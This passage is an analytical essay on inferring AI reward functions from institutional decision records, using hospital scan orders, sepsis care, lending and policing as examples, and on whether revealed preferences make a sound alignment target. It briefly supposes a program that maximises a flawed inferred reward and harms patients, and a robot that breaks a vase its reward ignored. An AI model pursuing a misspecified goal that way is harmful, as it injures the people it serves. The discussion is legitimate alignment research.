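The reward from summaries correlates more strongly with recovery and slightly less strongly with death. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients, the correlations almost vanished, so the method alone did not produce them. They also trained a treatment program on the reward. Patients whose doctors had treated them much as the program would have needed organ support for less time and came out of shock sooner. The pattern was similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

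These are associations, as Tan and colleagues say. The program tends to recommend light treatment for milder cases, so its recommendations may differ most from the choices of doctors whose patients were sicker than the measurements showed.

The method is better than IRL at removing institutional pressure. If doctors order needless tests to protect themselves, the reward should favour those tests only if the patients also did better. But the summaries are institutional records too. A doctor who writes one knows that a lawyer may read it, and may describe a death as inevitable when it was not, which would change the score from 1 to 2.

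Many of the values also come from the researchers' instructions to the language model. The instructions rank every survivor above every patient who died, even survivors sent to a hospice, and some patients and families would disagree with that ranking. The instructions also treat going home as a general sign of good recovery, though a hospital may send a patient home early because it needs the bed. But critics can read these instructions and object to them, which is harder to do with weights inferred from behaviour.

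Asking doctors directly is simpler. Singh and colleagues suggest that clinicians give a reason for each override with a click or two, choosing from options such as "not comfortable initiating" or "institutional protocol". A researcher could also ask a doctor what she would do for the patient at 3% risk if nobody could sue her, which would allow a comparison between regimes without having to find a second one. But she may never have faced that situation, and she has little reason to click on "fear of a lawsuit" in a file that a court might one day see.

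### Predicting choices in another hospital

An analyst can also test a corrected reward under different conditions, such as those after the staffing cut in the intensive care example. If the reward captures what doctors are pursuing, it should still predict their choices.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that a reward transfers exactly to a broad range of new environments only if the analyst has identified it up to a constant. The paper also gives an example in which a recovered reward leads to poor decisions once the consequences of actions change. However, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that records from several decision makers are sometimes enough to train an ideal program for one new environment, even when they don't determine the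 reward.

The choice of environments to observe also matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that select the most informative environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations the algorithms need. An analyst could use the same idea to decide which hospitals' records to request.

Errors in the first hospital's reward carry over to the second. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) reduces one source of error by estimating the reward and its consequences in the new environment together rather than in sequence. In a sepsis simulator with few expert records, this cut the error in the estimated value of patients' situations by 92% but improved the resulting treatment decisions by less than 2%. The method assumes that both environments share one reward and that the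 analyst has fixed the right anchor. Both assumptions hold by design in the simulator, but two real hospitals may not share a reward.

Testing an inferred reward at a second hospital can detect only the pressures that differ between the two hospitals. Suppose an analyst infers the ratio of 49 at one hospital and uses it to predict scans at another in the same state, with the same malpractice law. The prediction for the patient at 3% risk will probably be right, because doctors at both hospitals fear lawsuits. The reward passes the test even though it still reflects that fear. At a military hospital where the patient can't sue, the same reward predicts a scan that the doctor may not order. If the prediction fails, the cause could be the missing threat of a lawsuit, but the doctors there may also judge risk differently.

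The corrections need different data and leave different assumptions in place:

| Correction | Data it needs | What the analyst still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reward depend on the regime | Overrides under several contracts, from clinicians of overlapping capability | Which contract serves patients best |
| Subtract a pressure | Similar cases with and without the pressure | Nothing else changed, and the pressure did patients no good |
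| Check against outcomes | Results for patients treated in different ways, and how ill they were at the start | No hidden difference explains the results, and the outcome is the right one |
| Use notes or stated reasons | Discharge summaries, or doctors' answers | The writers were candid, and the scoring scale reflects the purpose of the service |
| Test the reward elsewhere | Choices in a second regime | The pressure differs between the regimes, and doctors judge risk in the same way |

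## Whether institutions' revealed preferences should guide an AI system

An *alignment target* is whatever designers build an AI system to pursue or respect. A hospital that automates its scan orders has to choose one, and the ratio of 49 inferred from its doctors' past choices is an obvious candidate. Even if the inference were perfect, the hospital would still have to decide whether the program should pursue what the doctors appear to have wanted.

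### The case for following the record

The main reason to infer goals from the record is that good goals are very hard to write by hand. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation, because its drafters can't foresee them all, can't describe some of them in terms a court could check, or can't spare the effort. Reward designers face the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect mistakes in rewards to be routine.

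A hospital's mission statement may promise to put patients first, but it won't specify how many needless scans are worth one clot found. The hospital's doctors have made that tradeoff thousands of times under real scarcity. A survey respondent can ask for both more scans and shorter queues, but doctors with only ten scan slots have to leave some patients out. They also drew on knowledge they might struggle to put into words, such as what a dangerously ill patient looks like.

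Institutions also answer to outsiders. Courts can find a hospital negligent, and voters can replace the officials who oversee a police force. Someone who defends learning from the decision record can therefore argue that the weight doctors give to avoiding lawsuits belongs in the inferred reward, because legislators and juries intended doctors to give it that weight. A designer who removed it would replace the judgement of those legislators and juries with her own.

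*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) also lists some practical advantages of learning from behaviour. The data are available, welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and a system that had learned people's preferences could react to events in real time.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The institution's recorded choices follow from one coherent preference.
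2. That preference gives everyone affected by the decisions their due weight.
3. The pressures that shaped the choices will still apply when an AI system makes them.
4. Therefore, an AI system that pursues the inferred preference will decide as the institution ought to.

Courts and voters mainly support the second premise. The third usually goes unstated.

### Whether an institution has one preference

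Suppose three doctors vote on who gets the last intensive care bed whenever two patients need it. Each has a clear order of priority:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Trauma | Sepsis | Surgery |
| Doctor B | Sepsis | Surgery | Trauma |
| Doctor C | Surgery | Trauma | Sepsis |

The committee favors trauma patients over sepsis patients by two votes to one, sepsis patients over surgical patients, and surgical patients over trauma patients. A reward function has to give each kind of patient a number, and no three numbers can reproduce this cycle. If the record holds equally many decisions of each kind, the softmax rule fits it best by giving all three kinds of patient the same value, which predicts that each side of every comparison is equally likely to be chosen. An analyst would conclude that the committee was indifferent, although it always decides each kind of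 comparison the same way.

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) traces this problem to the French mathematician Condorcet, who described it in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings that avoids all such problems and meets a few reasonable conditions must let one person dictate the result.

A group's reasons can also conflict with its decisions. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote to give up the rise only if they believe the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

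| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every employee reasons correctly, yet the group accepts all three reasons for sacrificing pay for safety and still votes against doing so. An analyst who saw only the final vote would infer that the company puts pay above safety, while one who saw only the votes on the reasons would infer the opposite.

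The employees could avoid the contradiction by voting on the reasons and accepting whatever follows, but then they would make a sacrifice that none of them wants. List and Pettit prove that any procedure that resembles majority voting in certain ways can produce inconsistent judgements from consistent members. A group therefore sometimes has to choose between following its members on every question and being consistent.

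List and Pettit later argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they consider such agents real in a functional sense and not reducible to the members' beliefs and preferences. If they are right, a hospital could have a preference that none of its doctors holds, and an analyst could sensibly look for it. But whether a group is an agent depends on how it is organised. *Collective Wisdom* contrasts a central bank's monetary policy committee, which has a procedure for reaching joint judgements, with a crowd of pedestrians, which has none.

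An emergency department falls between the two. Its doctors share guidelines and a budget, but each decides alone when to order a scan, and nobody reconciles their different thresholds. A content platform is closer to the committee because it has written rules and auditors who check reviewers against them. Choices are most likely to be coherent when a written policy makes them so, and in those cases an analyst can read the policy directly.

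*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea of group agency on the US Supreme Court. It examines 14 cases in which a majority of judges agreed on a ruling but no set of reasons for it had majority support. If later judges regarded the court as a single reasoning agent, they should have given the reasons as much authority as the ruling. The study used the language model GPT-5 to classify later citations as positive, negative or neutral. The ruling was received better than the leading set of reasons in nine cases, worse in three and equally well in two.

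The study concludes that judges treat the court as the sum of its members, but 14 cases and a small average difference are limited evidence for that. Still, the later judges relied on what a majority had supported and gave less weight to reasons that the court as a whole had never adopted. Analysts would do well to be similarly cautious about a reward inferred from a hospital's record, because the hospital has never adopted it as a reason either.

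Even one person may have no complete ranking to infer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and reasons as they go, and that some options can't be compared at all. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The decision to scan a patient may be narrow enough. A hospital's choice between more scanners and a better hospice probably isn't, so the first premise becomes less plausible as the program's tasks get broader.

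### Whether everyone affected gets due weight

Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer called Mark has a program that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. He learns that the program is making users' politics more polarised but does not change it. Because the program does exactly what Mark wants, the failure is only one of social alignment.

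Applying IRL to an institution's record is an attempt at direct alignment. Even if it succeeded completely, the learned reward would leave out externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation. The lender's recorded decisions gave no weight to what a refused borrower would have gained. When a Danish doctor prescribes an antibiotic, the resulting resistance mostly harms strangers.

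Courts and voters force institutions to consider outsiders, but unevenly. For example, a program trained on the records of US military hospitals could learn to test a patient less because he can't sue, regardless of his health. People can also be affected by a decision without having any say over the institution. Immigrants often can't vote for the officials who oversee the police who stop them, and a refused borrower may never find out that the lender misjudged him.

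Markets have a similar bias. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even the perfect market of economic theory weights people by what they owned at the start, so those who started with little have little influence. An institution that responds to paying customers will weight them the same way.

Gabriel separates several alignment targets that are easy to confuse. An AI system aligned with a person's revealed preferences does what his behaviour suggests he wants. One aligned with his interests promotes what is good for him, including his health, security and education. One aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it.

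Gabriel argues that people's choices can differ from what is good for them or others, because people choose things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and learn to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises similar objections and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment. The last of these problems, adaptation, is easy to miss in an institution. Patients whom a hospital has always hurried out may stop complaining, which makes the hurry look harmless. Doctors who have never had enough scan slots may come to regard rationing scans as good medicine.

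Aligning a system with interests would avoid some but not all of these problems. Gabriel notes that punishing an innocent scapegoat might prevent violence and so serve a society's collective interest, but would still be wrong. The same objection applies to a police program that cut crime by repeatedly searching innocent people from one group.

Gabriel objects that facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose, since everyone might be mistaken. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that research has concentrated on aligning AI with a single operator, but that society has to choose the principles together to keep some people from imposing their views on the rest.

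Korinek and Balwit offer a way to judge how much an institution may decide for itself. Members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Social alignment requires a system to respect only this *partial ordering*. Most people would probably agree that doctors should scan a breathless patient with a 30% risk of embolism and shouldn't scan one with a 0.01% risk, but there is no such agreement on whether the threshold should be 2% or 4%. Within that range, a hospital's record of past decisions may be as legitimate a guide as any other. But the record can't justify a choice that contradicts what society agrees on, however often the hospital has made that choice.

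### Which pressures an AI system inherits

A program doesn't get tired towards the end of a clinic session, and it has no overtime to avoid or bonus to earn. These pressures end when the program takes over, but their effect stays in the inferred reward. A budget limit still applies, since the hospital has the same number of scanners whoever orders the scans.

People cannot sue a program, but they may be able to sue the organisation that runs it or the company that made it. Korinek and Balwit observe that the norms binding an operator extend to its AI systems, so a civilian who may not kill may not program a robot to kill either. A British Columbia tribunal took this approach in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

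Liability law for AI is still uneven in 2026. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective system can claim against its manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so it wouldn't help a borrower wrongly refused a loan by a program. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability. The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, and courts decide many of these cases under ordinary negligence and product liability law, which is mostly set by the states.

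These differences change the ratio that would suit the operator. Suppose the doctor's ratio of 49 consists of 20 for harm to the patient, 25 for fear of a lawsuit and 4 for fear of blame. The hospital then automates the decision. It has insurance and spreads the risk over thousands of cases, so a lawsuit counts for only 10, and the doctor's fear of blame no longer counts. The ratio falls to 30, and the threshold for scanning rises from 2% to 3.2%. A program that kept the old ratio would go on scanning patients between those thresholds because of the doctor's concerns about lawsuits and blame, even though the hospital doesn't share them to the same degree.

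Automation could also raise the ratio. In the imagined trials described earlier, jurors sided with the patient more often when a radiologist had overruled an AI tool's warning. If a hospital that ignored its own software's alerts faced similar juries, a lawsuit might count for 40. The ratio would then be 60 and the threshold 1.6%.

Korinek and Balwit note that bias is easier to establish when an algorithm makes lending decisions than it was when individual loan officers made them. A lender that automates therefore faces closer scrutiny, a new pressure that its old decision records could not reflect.

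Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through the tools and institutions they use, so a new tool can change what they want. They cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when researchers described its results as a survival rate instead of a death rate. A program that displays a risk for every patient might similarly lead doctors to care about thresholds they had never thought about. The next version of the program would then learn from choices that the earlier version had influenced.

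The third premise is therefore reasonable for a fixed budget, and for a shortage of scanners until the hospital buys another. It fails for fatigue and bonuses. Whether it holds for liability has to be assessed separately for each system and country.

### Other places to find a goal

If the decision record is a doubtful target, designers need another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate standards suited to its social role, and that the system should follow them. For a program that orders scans, the negotiators would include patients harmed by blood thinners and patients whose clots doctors missed. The negotiators could give more weight to the opinions of those most exposed to harm, or let some people veto a proposal.

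People may not agree on which norms a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the norms people would accept if they did negotiate, and that each party can run its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. The first approach requires designers to predict what people would accept, which takes evidence about those people and leaves room for wishful thinking. The second doesn't work for a police force, because its decisions greatly affect people outside it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that people can agree on norms more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. For example, people who disagree about what a hospital bed is worth can still agree that a hospital must not discharge unstable patients to free beds.

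Negotiation also takes time and organisation. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that it burdens communities with producing and communicating their values, so the result may depend on how well equipped they are to do it. Averaging the participants' answers can also lose information. In Li's example, nurses may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, and pooling the two groups would blur that difference.

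Legislators can impose requirements directly. Korinek and Balwit list bans, minimum standards, rights to sue, and taxes on harmful side effects. A tax on each antibiotic prescription, for instance, would make a clinic take account of resistance even if its program didn't. But someone would have to estimate the harm to set the tax, and laws tend to come late. Mass surveillance needed little regulation when it required many human watchers, but Korinek and Balwit argue that new limits are necessary now that AI has made it cheap. Legal demands can also have unintended effects, as when fraud suits drove large banks out of lending to low-income home buyers.

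Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look instead to the unwritten norms that complete ordinary contracts. They borrow the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because nobody included vases in the reward. A worker on the same terms walks round it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows she could lose money, her job or her peace of mind if she broke one. They would have an AI system similarly predict which actions a community would punish or condemn, and give those actions negative weight.

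They don't want designers to install a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends on the setting. Nobody may care about the vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but if the vase is sacred, even the patients waiting for the equipment may want the worker to go round it.

Under their proposal, an AI system in a hospital could copy a doctor who orders a needless scan to avoid a lawsuit, because she is predicting, perhaps very well, what her community will punish. To prevent this, designers would have to separate what people judge wrong from what they penalise. A jury may punish a reasonable decision because it turned out badly, so the system should predict how people would judge the decision given only what the doctor knew at the time.

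Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that people's preferences about socially sensitive actions come partly from anticipating how others will respond. If so, an analyst who removed the effect of every social pressure from the ratio of 49 might not be left with a purely medical preference.

### Why these goals still depend on practice

A good defence of the scan log against all three proposals is that designers who reject it may end up reading the hospital's values from other documents. The norms of a good emergency doctor come largely from guidelines and habits that developed in hospitals, under the same fear of lawsuits. The legal standard of care often depends on what competent doctors customarily do, so if most of them order too many tests, over-testing can become the legal standard. A community's sanctions appear in court judgements, dismissals and disciplinary files, which are institutional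 records too.

This shows that designers need to draw on institutional practice, but not that they should take their goal from the choices alone. Practice also includes the reasons people give, the objections they raise and the decisions they reverse, as when the US bank cancelled its volume bonuses.

Reasons are also easier to dispute than inferred weights. If a guideline recommends a scan based on an old study that overestimated the danger of small clots, a critic can point to a better study. But she can't dispute an inferred ratio of 49 until somebody explains where it came from.

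Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as information about values, which makes them useful as proxies but not as targets. They argue that chatbot developers already use preferences this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate higher. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their ratings are evidence about a standard rather than their own desires. A hospital could similarly ask experienced doctors whether past scan orders were good care, instead of assuming they were because a doctor placed them.

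### Four uses for a record

A hospital can have a program maximise the reward inferred from its record. This is the most demanding use, because all three premises have to hold and maximising can turn a small error into a large one. In the antibiotic study of intensive care patients, the inferred reward kept growing as a patient's temperature fell below normal. That is a minor flaw in a description of doctors who rarely see such temperatures, but a program maximising the reward might lower patients' temperatures too far. This use is easiest to defend for a narrow, routine task that affects few outsiders, in an institution whose rules and resources are not about to change.

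The record can instead serve as evidence about what the goal should be. The people setting the goal would compare the doctors' ratio of 49 with the ratio of about 55 implied by the medical threshold of 1.8%, and would be reassured that the two are close. If the doctors' ratio had been 200, the hospital would have wanted to know why before automating anything. The record can be useful evidence without being right, as long as people have some idea of how it might be wrong.

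A hospital can also use the record to limit a program whose goal comes from elsewhere. The program might have to refer a case to a doctor whenever it would otherwise take an action that doctors have rarely taken for similar patients. Partial identifiability doesn't affect this limit, which depends only on how often doctors took each action, and the record shows that directly.

Gabriel mentions a more formal version, the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by its own goal, keeps the best tenth, say, and picks from those at random in proportion to how often people choose them. Because it picks only actions people take, its expected harm is at most ten times theirs, even if its goal is badly wrong. If it keeps the best half instead, the limit drops to twice theirs, but it has less room to improve on what people do.

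Limiting an AI system to actions like those an institution has taken before protects against strange actions, but still allows wrongs the institution commits routinely. A police program limited to what officers usually do could still lead to innocent Black drivers being searched more often than innocent white drivers, as happened in Durham. A medical program with the same kind of limit would have to refer a better treatment to a doctor just because it was new.

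The fourth use is to audit the institution. An analyst works out what the recorded choices imply and asks the people in charge whether they endorse it. If a hospital's threshold turned out to be 2% for insured patients and 5% for uninsured ones, the managers would have to explain the gap or close it. Signs of institutional pressure, which would be errors in an AI system's goal, are findings in an audit. Korinek and Balwit recommend assessing the effects of AI systems much as governments assess the environmental effects of a new road, and an audit of the old decisions would provide a baseline for that assessment.

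An audit alone can't be conclusive, because several explanations may fit the same choices. The uninsured patients might have been declining scans they couldn't afford, so the auditor has to ask doctors and patients. Staff who expect an audit may also change what they write down. It is best to start the audit before the program is in use, because afterwards the log will mix the program's choices with the doctors' own.
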